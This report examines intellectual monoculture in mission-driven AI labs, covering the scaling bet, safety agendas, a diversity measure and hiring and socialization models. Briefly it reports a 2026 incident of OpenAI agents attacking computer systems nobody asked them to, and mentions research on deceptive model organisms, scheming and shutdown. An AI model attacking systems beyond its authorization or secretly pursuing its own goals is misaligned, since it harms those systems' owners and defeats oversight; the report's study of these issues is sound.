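# Intellectual monoculture in mission-driven AI labs and its costs for safety

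## AI labs, the scaling bet and what intellectual monoculture means

In an intellectual monoculture, a group's research rests on the same few assumptions, and little serious work tests the alternatives. The phrase comes from farming, where a district that plants one variety of one crop gets a good harvest in most years but risks losing all of it to a single disease. Research can have the same weakness, and it could matter more than usual in artificial intelligence because a few companies both build the most capable systems and employ many of the people who study how those systems might do harm.

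A *frontier lab* is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in the world, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. These three are also, to varying degrees, *mission-driven labs*, meaning that they use a stated purpose beyond profit to recruit and motivate staff and to justify decisions. That purpose is, roughly, to make the arrival of very powerful AI go well. Many people in these labs also expect such AI to come from making today's kinds of models larger and training them on more data. A lab whose staff agree on both the purpose and this expectation may study the dangers that fit their view and neglect the rest. Their agreement may also help them get difficult safety work done that a divided organization would still be debating.

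### Three founding missions

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit. OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to make money. Its founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if built or used wrongly. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release with that wording, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase from OpenAI's website. The copy on the company's site in 2026 lacks the word "safely".

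OpenAI made a fuller commitment in its 2018 Charter. It promised to do the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The mission statements in its tax filings later moved away from these commitments. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), compares the versions from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 the organization wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". By 2021 it meant to develop and deploy that technology itself, and the 2024 statement is a single sentence that doesn't mention safety. Mission wording has some legal weight, as Willison notes, but it is weak evidence about what a lab's researchers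 work on.

DeepMind's founders were concerned about safety, though their founding slogan did not mention it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010. Their mission, which Fortune attributes to Hassabis, was "solving intelligence" first and then applying the result to every other problem. Legg had written a doctoral thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence" and went on to lead the company's technical safety team for AGI, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. Suleyman pushed hardest for Google, which bought the company, to accept an ethics and safety board, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, to form Google DeepMind, which now describes its work as building AI "safely and responsibly".

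Anthropic is the clearest case. When it announced its first $124 million of funding, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said it would spend the money on computationally intensive research to make large-scale AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. From that first announcement, the company treated safety largely as a property of large models, to be studied by building them.

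### The scaling bet: what researchers measured and what the labs decided

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its *loss* is a measure of how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss on text the model has not seen falls as a power law in three quantities: the computation spent on training, the amount of data, and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The programming podcast CoRecursive gives a plain account of the result. For computation the relation has the form

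L = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the loss, C is the computation, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Take α = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the computation then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11 percent. The next tenfold increase takes another 11 percent off what remains. Progress gets steadily more expensive, but a company can forecast it before spending the money, and that is an unusual thing to be able to say about research.

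New measurements have made it hard to argue that the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, have run out. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) took the same data as overdue confirmation from inside a closed lab. The data refute the claim that pretraining had stalled, but they are weaker support for the 2020 power law because they are plotted by date. Bigger models, better data and better methods all lower the loss, and the plot doesn't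 show how much each contributed.

Another limitation is that loss measures how well a model predicts text, while people's hopes and fears are about what it can do. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges this gap. The company estimated that training computation had grown about 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, and about another 50-fold to the best models of 2023. It expected a further 1,000-fold increase over five years. Getting from those numbers to human-level ability, it wrote, "requires that we use intuition – albeit informed intuition". On that basis, it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent.

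The intuition has held up so far. Anthropic recalled that in 2019 its future founders thought logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling images alongside text might each block progress, and that several of these obstacles had been overcome by 2023. By September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become too fast, mainly because AI had begun to help build its successors. Still, the intuition is a forecast that has proved right over several years, which is different from a curve fitted to data.

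The *scaling bet* is an organization's decision to concentrate on making current kinds of model larger and training them on more data and computation, which goes further than accepting the curve or the forecast. In its Charter, OpenAI justified this by saying that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities, since policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic gave a more detailed argument that bears directly on which safety research gets done. It wrote that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method's behavior changes as models grow. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it. Amodei made the same point in 2026, saying that slowing down in 2023 to study the alignment of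 that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

None of this follows from the scaling law. One could accept every measurement and still conclude that nobody should build the larger model, or that the urgent task is to find a kind of AI that is easier to control. Anthropic itself described a "difficult trade-off", because safety research at the frontier may speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. A lab's confidence in the strategy therefore needs support from something other than loss curves.

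The labs also differ in how they have made the bet. According to the publisher's description of Mallaby's *The infinity machine* (2026), DeepMind never saw large language models as the only path to AGI, which left it unprepared for ChatGPT but also kept its research broader. A publisher's description is likely to be favorable, but this one fits DeepMind's record of game-playing systems and of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is at the other end. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI looks like a diverse set of techniques only from afar, and that most of them harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

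### The main safety agendas

A *safety agenda* is a line of research with its own account of how AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. Nine come up often:

- Researchers who work on *learning from human feedback* ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model toward the answers people prefer.
- *Interpretability* researchers take a trained network apart to find the internal computations behind its behavior, in the hope of spotting, for instance, a model that only pretends to cooperate.
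- Work on *robustness* aims to keep a model's behavior acceptable on unusual inputs, including inputs that an attacker has designed to break it.
- *Dangerous-capability evaluations* measure whether a model could do some specified harmful thing, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen.
- *Model organisms of misalignment* are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or to pursue bad goals, so that they can study the fault and try out cures, much as biologists use fruit flies.
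- *Multi-agent safety* concerns harm that comes from many AI systems interacting, even where each one behaves acceptably alone.
- *Safety by design* is the attempt to build AI whose structure rules out certain failures, instead of training a general system first and correcting it later.
- *Theoretical work on agents* uses mathematics and philosophy to ask what goal-directed systems in general tend to do, for example whether they would let people switch them off.
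- Research on *harms from deployed products* follows what happens to people now, through bias, fraud, emotional dependence or lost work.

A researcher's agenda affects how they interpret an event. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Someone trained in human feedback may see one badly trained model, copied many times. A specialist in multi-agent safety would see a failure of the group itself, which correcting each copy might not fix. Both could be partly right, but a lab that employs only one of them will probably test only one explanation.

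Anthropic's 2023 list of research areas, one example of a lab's selection, had six headings: interpretability; scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI; process-oriented learning, in which trainers reward a model's steps and not only its results; the study of how models generalize from their training; tests for dangerous failure modes, including small models trained to misbehave; and effects on society. It had no heading for multi-agent safety, safety by design or the theory of agents. Process-oriented learning could count as safety by design, since it aims to remove an incentive for bad behavior. Anthropic also wrote that theoretical work has a place, but it expected research grounded in experiments to matter most. The list shows that a long and sincere plan can still have gaps, though a three-year-old plan from one company is weak evidence of what the labs publish.

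### What the definition includes and excludes

A group is an intellectual monoculture if its research rests on few assumptions and it does little serious work on the alternatives. An assumption here is a premise that an agenda needs in order to be useful. When several agendas need the same premise, it is a *shared assumption*, and they all fail if it is false. Work is serious if it has people whose job it is, enough computation to get a result, and some chance that the leadership would act on that result. A reading group or a skeptical memo does not qualify. The obvious place to look for serious work on alternatives is a *dissenting agenda*, which is a safety agenda that rests on an assumption the leadership rejects or ignores.

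Focus is different from monoculture, though the two are easily confused. A small company that works only on interpretability has no duty to cover everything, and it may add to the variety of the field if few others do that work. A narrow focus becomes a problem when a lab relies on its own research to decide whether its own models are safe, because those decisions will miss whatever the research leaves out.

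Agreement can also be *well-founded consensus*. Chemists agree that atoms exist, and this is not a weakness in chemistry, because generations of experiments could have shown otherwise and did not. AI safety is a young subject, and much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so fewer of its premises have been tested as thoroughly. Some have, and it would be silly to reopen those just for the sake of variety.

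In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term *groupthink* for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves and pressure anyone who voices them. Groupthink is a way of reaching decisions, whereas monoculture is a condition of the research, however it came about. A lab could develop a monoculture without any social pressure by hiring only people who already agreed. Conversely, a board can fall into groupthink over a product launch while the lab's research teams continue to disagree productively.

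Commercial pressure produces symptoms similar to those of intellectual monoculture. Training on human feedback makes a model safer in some respects and a far better product. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often argue over whether the technique was "really" safety research, and answered that it was. Suppose a lab funds ten projects of that sort and none on the theory of agents. Its managers may believe the theory is useless, or they may think it important but have customers to satisfy. The list of projects would look the same in both cases, but hiring skeptics could help only in the first, because it would not reduce the commercial pressure.

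### Team, lab, industry, field

Monoculture can exist at four levels: the team, the lab, the industry made up of all the labs, and the research field, which adds universities, non-profits and government institutes. A finding at one level may not hold at another. If four labs of equal size each work from a single assumption that the other three reject, every lab is uniform but the industry has four approaches. If all four labs instead split their effort evenly between the same two assumptions, each lab becomes more varied but the industry is left with only two approaches.

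Something like the second arrangement may describe how labs made their products behave in 2023. Legg told TIME that for Gemini, Google's largest model at the time, Google DeepMind was, like other developers of big models, using a range of alignment techniques or variants of them "rather than anything particularly different". He thought more interesting techniques might become necessary a generation or two later. So a company with an unusually broad research program was protecting its main product in much the same way as its rivals. This is weak evidence because it rests on one remark in a magazine profile, though the remark came from the person in charge of the work.

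Variety in the wider field only partly makes up for uniform labs. Anthropic argued in 2023 that serious safety research on large models needs more than a customer's paid access, and that a lab must develop the systems itself to do interpretability work and further training. If that is right, a university group with a rival assumption can publish the idea but cannot easily test it on the large models where a test would matter most. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument because it helped justify the company's existence. The argument also makes what happens inside the labs, including Anthropic, more important.

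### Counting approaches, and why topics mislead

The simplest way to measure variety is to count projects. A better way takes account of how much effort each one gets. The *effective number of approaches* is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of effort:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ is the share of effort that goes to the first approach, p₂ the share that goes to the second, and so on. The sum of squares is the chance that two hours of research, picked at random from everything a lab did in a year, went to the same approach. The effective number equals the number of approaches when the shares are equal and is lower when they are unequal. Token projects barely raise it. A lab that gives 96 percent of its effort to one approach and 1 percent to each of four others has five approaches but an effective number of about 1.08.

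A hypothetical Lab A divides its effort equally among five topics: human feedback, interpretability, robustness, capability evaluations and model organisms. Its work on all five is useful only if future AI is a scaled-up language model. A hypothetical Lab B spends 60 percent of its effort on one topic and 40 percent on another, and the two rest on different assumptions about what future AI will be.

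| | Shares by topic | Effective number by topic | Shares by assumption | Effective number by assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | five at 20% | 1 / 0.20 = 5 | one at 100% | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| Lab B | 60% and 40% | 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9 | 60% and 40% | 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9 |

Lab A looks more than twice as varied as Lab B when measured by topic, but Lab B has almost twice the variety when measured by assumption. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the most dangerous future systems will not be scaled-up language models. Lab A then has a one in ten chance that all five of its programs have prepared it for the wrong thing, and a sixth program of the same kind would not change that chance. Lab B would lose at most the part of its work that depended on language models. This does not make Lab B the better lab, because if the most dangerous systems do turn out to be scaled-up language models, Lab A has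 five attempts at the problem and Lab B may have only one useful attempt.

Anyone using this measure has to decide what counts as one assumption. All AI safety research shares some broad premises, such as that AI could do harm, and no two projects agree on every detail. The number is therefore meaningless until its user names the assumption. It is useful to name assumptions that informed people dispute and that would make the work ineffective if they were false. Agendas can also depend on an assumption to different degrees. For example, some interpretability methods might still work if the kind of network changed, while a filter built for chat messages might not.

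The effective number also depends on how effort is measured. A lab might have 30 percent of its safety staff working from an alternative assumption but give them only 5 percent of the computation. Its effective number would be about 1.7 measured by staff and 1.1 measured by computation. The second figure is probably more accurate where experiments need large models.

Whether Anthropic's 2023 plan counts as diversified depends on which assumption is examined. The company described a "portfolio approach" that spread its work over three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques already come close to making AI safe. In the intermediate ones, safety takes a large scientific effort. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and the company's job is to prove it and sound the alarm. The portfolio is therefore diversified over how hard safety will be, more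 so than if the company had a settled opinion on that question. It is much less diversified over what kind of system will need to be made safe, since most of the listed work concerns large neural networks of the current type, especially language models. Anthropic allowed that its whole picture of rapid progress might be "completely wrongheaded", which is more than most companies concede, but this is a much smaller commitment than paying people to work as if that picture were wrong.

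### Two harder cases

If all of a lab's researchers accept the same assumption because the evidence for it is strong, the lab's effective number is 1. Whether it is a monoculture then depends on the second condition. It is not a monoculture if some of its researchers still run experiments that could overturn the assumption and have the means to do them properly, even though they all accept it. If the lab has stopped testing the assumption, it is a monoculture. The term describes the state of the lab's research, so a monoculture can still be right and may do no harm.

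The record on scaling is strong evidence that larger models become more capable, but it is not evidence that learning from human feedback will keep working in those models, or that testing one model at a time will reveal the worst failures. A lab has to keep these claims separate, and it can slip from the first to the others without noticing because the same people believe them all and the first keeps coming true.

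The other case is a lab whose staff argue openly about risk. Some think catastrophe is likely and others think it is remote, and nobody is penalized for saying so, but they all work on training language models with feedback. This lab is free of groupthink, but it is still a monoculture because the definition concerns people's research, not their opinions. Anthropic's 2023 statement gives a small example of how people can disagree strongly while sharing a premise. The company wrote that the vast majority of its internal disagreement about forecasting human-level AI was over how large a jump in ability to expect from a given jump in computation. That dispute has large consequences, but everyone in it has already accepted that computation is the thing to extrapolate from.

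Open argument is still useful, because people who argue are more likely to notice when a premise begins to fail, and a research agenda that nobody is allowed to mention will never be funded. But if people only talk about a worry, nobody runs experiments on it, and experiments are mostly what a lab will have to go on when it decides whether to release a model.

The worry about mission-driven labs raises three questions. The first is whether safety researchers at labs that have made the scaling bet work from fewer assumptions than researchers elsewhere, or than they would have otherwise. Published papers can answer some of this, though labs keep part of their work private. The second is whether the bet causes this narrowing, since customers' demands, the founders' earlier specialties and the convenience of having a language model to hand could each produce the same list of projects. The third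 is whether narrowing makes AI less safe. This report calls that effect the *safety cost*, the added chance of serious harm because researchers missed a problem, studied it late or met it with defenses that fail together. Even if the bet does narrow a lab's research, the lab could still prevent more harm by working in depth from the right assumption than by spreading its research across several.

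## How a shared mission makes a lab's beliefs uniform

Psychologists and economists have described several ordinary processes that lead an organization's members to think alike without being ordered to, and a strong mission can speed up most of these processes. The evidence that they operate in AI labs is patchier than the theory. It is mostly journalism and memoir, and much of it concerns one company, Anthropic.

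### Who applies, who gets in and who stays

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organization takes its character from its members. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers pick the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. This cycle, which Schneider called attraction-selection-attrition, makes the staff more alike over time even if nobody changes their mind.

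Even weak filters can make a lab's beliefs much more uniform. Suppose half of all qualified researchers believe that scaling will lead to human-level AI and half doubt it. Compared with doubters, believers are twice as likely to apply to a certain lab, one and a half times as likely to be hired if they apply, and one and a half times as likely to stay for three years if hired. The ratio of believers to doubters rises from 1 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, so about 82 percent of the researchers who remain are believers.

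In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested the idea on the personality scores of about 13,000 managers in 142 organizations. They found that managers in the same organization resembled one another. This is decent evidence for the cycle as a whole, but personality differs from belief, and data collected at one time from people already in their jobs can't show which filter made them similar.

Anthropic's founding team was filtered by belief before the company existed. All seven founders came from OpenAI, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) says they left mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. The split probably made both companies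 more uniform, since OpenAI lost some of its most worried staff and Anthropic started with few people who did not share their worries.

The company has also screened recruits for commitment to its mission. Even those applying for back-office and policy jobs went through a "culture interview", according to a November 2026 Washington Post account that drew on interviews with more than a dozen people and was excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). A hiring manager described it in a text to a rejected candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

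Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that an employee nominated for the task conducts Anthropic's culture interview from suggested questions. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Two former employees said the question was added later, though the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the culture interview has existed since the company began.

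This is good evidence that Anthropic selects for motives, but weaker evidence that it selects for opinions about research. The stock question seems to favor people who would put safety ahead of money, and they might be more willing than others to abandon the scaling bet if the evidence turned against it. In practice the two kinds of selection probably overlap, because the communities where people care most about the mission also have fairly settled views about how AI will develop. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so the process may also partly reward skill at working out what the interviewer wants to hear. Selecting for that skill is a problem in a lab that needs its staff to report bad news.

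Dario Amodei has since asked new recruits to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). The request is partly a way to put pressure on competitors. It may also strengthen the recruits' commitment a little, since someone who has told a rival that they joined for the mission will find it harder to decide a year later that the mission rests on a mistake.

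### What agreement buys and what it costs

Employers have sound reasons to want staff who agree with them. The economist Eric Van den Steen set out these reasons in *Culture Clash* (2010), which defines a company's culture as the beliefs and values its members share. In his model, when members share more of these, managers delegate more and monitor less. People put more effort into carrying out projects, coordinate faster, communicate more, spend less time lobbying one another and are more satisfied. The drawbacks are that they experiment less and collect less information.

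Agreement can discourage testing. Suppose a researcher is 80 percent sure that a safety technique works and could run an experiment to settle the question. If the boss is equally sure, the lab will use the technique anyway, so the researcher sees only a 20 percent chance that the experiment will change the decision. If the boss thinks the technique is useless, the lab will drop it unless someone shows that it works, so the researcher sees an 80 percent chance. Disagreement gives the researcher more reason to run the experiment, and without it the lab may never discover that the technique doesn't work.

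The economists Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), asked what happens when employees care about the mission itself. In their model an employee chooses an effort *e*, which is also the project's chance of success, at a personal cost of e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. It is worth θ to the employee, on top of any bonus *b*, and θ is higher if the two share a mission. The employee does best by choosing

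e = b + θ

and an employer who knows this, and whose employee has no better offer elsewhere, does best by setting

b = (π − θ) / 2

as long as π is larger than θ. Motivation therefore replaces part of the bonus and still raises effort. With π at 0.5, and leaving out the fixed wage, the numbers might look like this:

| Employee | θ | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
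| Shares the mission | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Prefers another mission | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The employee who shares the mission succeeds more often for half the bonus. But Besley and Ghatak also conclude that matching people on mission leads to conservatism and makes an organization more expensive to change. In the same example, if the employer adopts a different mission and keeps the same employee, θ drops from 0.3 to 0.1. The new mission would then have to be worth 0.7 to the employer, 40 percent more than the old one, to break even. On these numbers, an employer could be right to keep the old mission even knowing that the new one was better.

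Top AI researchers have other offers, and the model has a separate result for that case. When an employee's outside offer is high enough, it alone determines effort, and motivation only reduces the bonus needed to keep them. A lab in that position can pay smaller bonuses because of its mission, but it gets no extra effort, and it would have to pay larger bonuses if it changed the mission. The result applies to research only if staff are attached to a particular research direction as well as to the general goal of safe AI. Someone who joined to make AI safe might be happy to hear that a different method works better, but someone who joined because they believe in interpretability would be less happy.

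Besley and Ghatak's later paper, *The Evolution of Motivation* (2017), models a workplace where existing workers socialize new ones. In the model, low bonus pay strengthens the incentive to become a motivated employee, and a motivated workforce lets the employer keep bonuses low. Fore reports that a stock-market flotation created hundreds of millionaires. That pushes in the opposite direction, so it is unsurprising that Amodei worries about motives now.

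### How newcomers learn the house view

Selection determines what people believe when they arrive. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organization theorist James March (1991) simulated what happens to those beliefs afterward, using a very simple model of an organization.

1. Reality consists of 30 yes-or-no questions. Each has a correct answer, which nobody can look up.
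2. Fifty people start with random beliefs. On each question a person holds yes, no or no opinion.
3. The organization has its own official beliefs, which March called the *code*. It starts with no opinion on anything.
4. In each round, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, that person adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁. This is the speed of socialization.
5. In the same round, the code learns from the people who are right about more questions than it is. If most of that group disagree with the code on some question, it switches to their answer with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number in the group who disagree minus the number who don't. A higher p₂ means a code that learns faster.
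6. The rounds continue until everyone agrees with the code, whether or not it is correct. After that nothing can change.

March ran each combination of settings 80 times. The organization ended up with more knowledge when socialization was slow than when it was fast, especially if the code learned quickly. The best results by far came from combining a code that learned quickly with people who learned from it slowly.

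This happens because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. Suppose it has one answer wrong and 20 of the 50 people have that answer right. If p₁ is 0.9, each of them has a one in a thousand chance of still holding the right answer after three rounds, and the organization has almost certainly lost it for good. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance is 73 percent, so about 15 people still hold the right answer, and the code has had three opportunities to learn it from them. This loss is hard to avoid because each person usually gains by conforming, since the code is closer to the truth than the average person is. The organization can therefore end up knowing less even when everyone has good reason to defer.

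Anthropic works hard on the equivalent of p₁. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, communicates through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff, jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests". According to the Post, as excerpted by Slashdot, this output has produced "a constellation of beliefs treated as obvious, urgent and righteous", including that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development and that Claude, Anthropic's model, might be conscious. Amodei says he spends up to 40 percent of his time on culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, a later article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, credits constant communication and plain language with keeping 3,500 employees aligned.

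Nobody in March's model observes reality directly, whereas a lab can train an AI system and see what it does. The model is therefore a poor guide to how a lab learns about today's systems. It fits better for questions that no experiment can settle yet, such as whether current training methods will still work on systems far more capable than their makers. Those are also the questions on which uniform beliefs would do the most harm to safety. Even there, the model overstates how well a lab can learn, because it assumes that the code can learn from whoever is closest to the truth, and nobody knows who that is in a dispute about machines that do not exist.

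*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, an extension of March's simulation, found that a low level of staff turnover is beneficial and offsets some of the damage from fast socialization. But newcomers bring missing knowledge only if they disagree with some of the lab's official beliefs when they arrive, so fast growth alone doesn't protect a lab. Selection and socialization are worse together than either is alone, because a culture interview that screened for the official beliefs would filter out the disagreement that makes fast socialization tolerable.

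### Why doubters go quiet

People can also keep disagreeing but stop saying so. The economist Canice Prendergast explained one way this happens in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A manager pays a worker to investigate something but cannot check the answer directly, so the manager rewards reports that match their own impression. The worker has some idea of what the manager thinks and can earn more by shading the report toward that opinion. Stronger rewards make the worker investigate harder but also shade more, so a company that wants honest reports may have to weaken the incentives that make people work.

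In Prendergast's model, workers slant their reports toward the manager's opinion because there is no independent check on the reports, even if no one is cowardly or tyrannical. Much safety research lacks such a check, since a forecast about future AI may not be confirmed or refuted for years. Workers also need to know the manager's opinion to slant a report precisely, and when a chief executive explains his views twice a month, they don't have to guess. This openness is clearly useful too, partly because staff can argue with a view only if they know what it is. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic's researchers slant their reports, but the conditions under which the model predicts slanting are present.

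Colleagues can silence doubt, just as managers can. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, show how shared beliefs can give rise to social norms that people then enforce even against their own beliefs. An organization's norms may then drift from what its members think. Li and Van den Steen find such norms more likely in attractive organizations, which would include a lab where many people badly want to work.

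*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is the most useful account of how this feels from inside. It covers October 2022 to May 2023, when about forty people worked in a cramped office in San Francisco. Ivan Vendrov was junior and wrote little down at the time, and he gives the gist of conversations from memory. He warns that emotionally intense moments are overrepresented and that the memoir is not a description of what Anthropic is like.

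A conversation at one lunch comes close to what Li and Van den Steen describe. Someone said that everybody was there because they were worried about existential risk, and a teammate replied that some people just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the subject changed. So even when there were only forty staff, they did not all think alike, and one of them was willing to say so. The pause suggests that the remark was still slightly improper.

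By November, Vendrov himself thought that the company's high-level alignment work didn't add up, because he could not see how making "Helpful, Honest, Harmless" assistants would scale. "I swallow my doubts," he writes. He kept quiet because his colleagues were brilliant, the leadership was "very responsive to criticism", the company was taking an empirical approach, and he knew from experience that he liked his own grand theories too much. These reasons differ from the ones in Prendergast's model. In December Vendrov still felt that the work was not what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments.

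Deferring in this way is different from being intimidated, and it may not be a failure. Vendrov may have been wrong, in which case he was right to defer to better-informed colleagues. But a new employee who defers for those reasons will do so whether or not the colleagues are right, as long as they are clever and confident. Leaders who welcome criticism cannot respond to it if nobody voices it. They may even reassure a doubter that someone must have raised the point already.

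He told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in. The manager told him to work more hours so that he could do those projects in addition to what the organization needed. The alternative work was allowed, but it had no working hours and no priority, so it would not count as serious work on an alternative.

The memoir also contains evidence that customer demand was a bigger cause than belief. Vendrov had expected to help decide how Anthropic would deploy its models for public benefit, but found that most of the decisions had already been made in favor of "boring use cases" such as customer support, which would bring in revenue to train bigger models. When someone asked on Twitter why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the personality of a traumatized bureaucrat, he thought it was obviously because corporate customers and governments wanted that.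 If he was right, the two labs gave their assistants the same personality, despite having different cultures, because they were selling to the same customers.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In OpenAI's early years, a tight-knit group formed inside a company that did not share its outlook. According to 赵's profile of Amodei on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, OpenAI had a bright, open culture when he led safety there, but a former executive said the safety team felt like a priesthood. From 2018 Amodei pushed for reviews of research before publication, in case rivals could exploit it, and he wrote memos on an offline computer and handed them out on paper. In 2019 his team held up talks over a $1 billion Microsoft investment for several months, arguing that GPT-3 might amount to AGI.

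GPT-3 was nothing of the kind, so this looks like a case of a close group talking itself into an error. The story is second-hand, though, and some of it comes from people on the other side of the quarrel. It also shows how disagreement between groups can be useful. While the worried and the optimistic worked in one company, each group had to persuade the other before anything large happened. The same profile quotes someone close to Anthropic's founders as saying that fear of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, became a rallying cry for them. After they left, the two groups no longer worked together, so neither had to persuade the other.

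Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the company's commercial side. He said that OpenAI had still had room for people whose research had no obvious commercial use while he was there, though that was probably harder by the time he spoke. His account fits a lab that had less room for variety once it had products to sell.

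Less evidence is available about Google DeepMind. Transformer describes DeepMind in the early 2010s as giving people the freedom to pursue alignment and interpretability with more resources than a university could offer. It also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the most detailed kind of interpretability research. Anthropic's leaders are strongly associated with this research. At least on this question, two labs that made similar bets on scale have reached different conclusions about which safety research is worth funding.

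### A small world outside the labs

An article in Transformer gives reasons to doubt that labs draw their staff from different communities, which could keep the industry varied even if each lab were uniform. Safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share friends, houses and partners with people at the labs. Donors with ties to effective altruism support much of the non-profit research, and one of them, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The same circle of donors pays for programs that train newcomers, such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors and has seen applications grow about twentyfold in three years. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which if anything makes its criticism more credible.

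These ties can spread an idea quickly through the whole field. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. In a 2024 paper, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more mundane reasons why academics had joined in: students need advisors, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." These remarks describe a plausible way for one lab's enthusiasm to become a field's priority without anyone having tested it against the alternatives. Neither proves that the topic is overfunded, and Hendrycks has research priorities of his own.

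Insularity also weakens outside checks on results. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. A common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", the possibility that an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that a small set of overlapping authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behavior. It compares this with 1970s research on teaching language to apes, in which hopeful researchers saw more in the animals' signs than was there. The paper takes scheming seriously and calls for better experiments for that reason.

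Insiders can fairly reply that for years most academics dismissed the subject as fringe, and the small community did the work because nobody else would. Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months. This explains how the field became insular, but it doesn't make the shared beliefs any better tested.

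### When the lab's own model suggests the research

A newer source of uniformity is the AI itself. If AI now helps to build its successors, as Amodei says, researchers will also ask it what to try next. Hundreds of people who would once have had different hunches may then consult the same model. And since a lab trains its model partly on its own judgments of what makes a good answer, the model's advice could repeat the lab's existing opinions while seeming independent.

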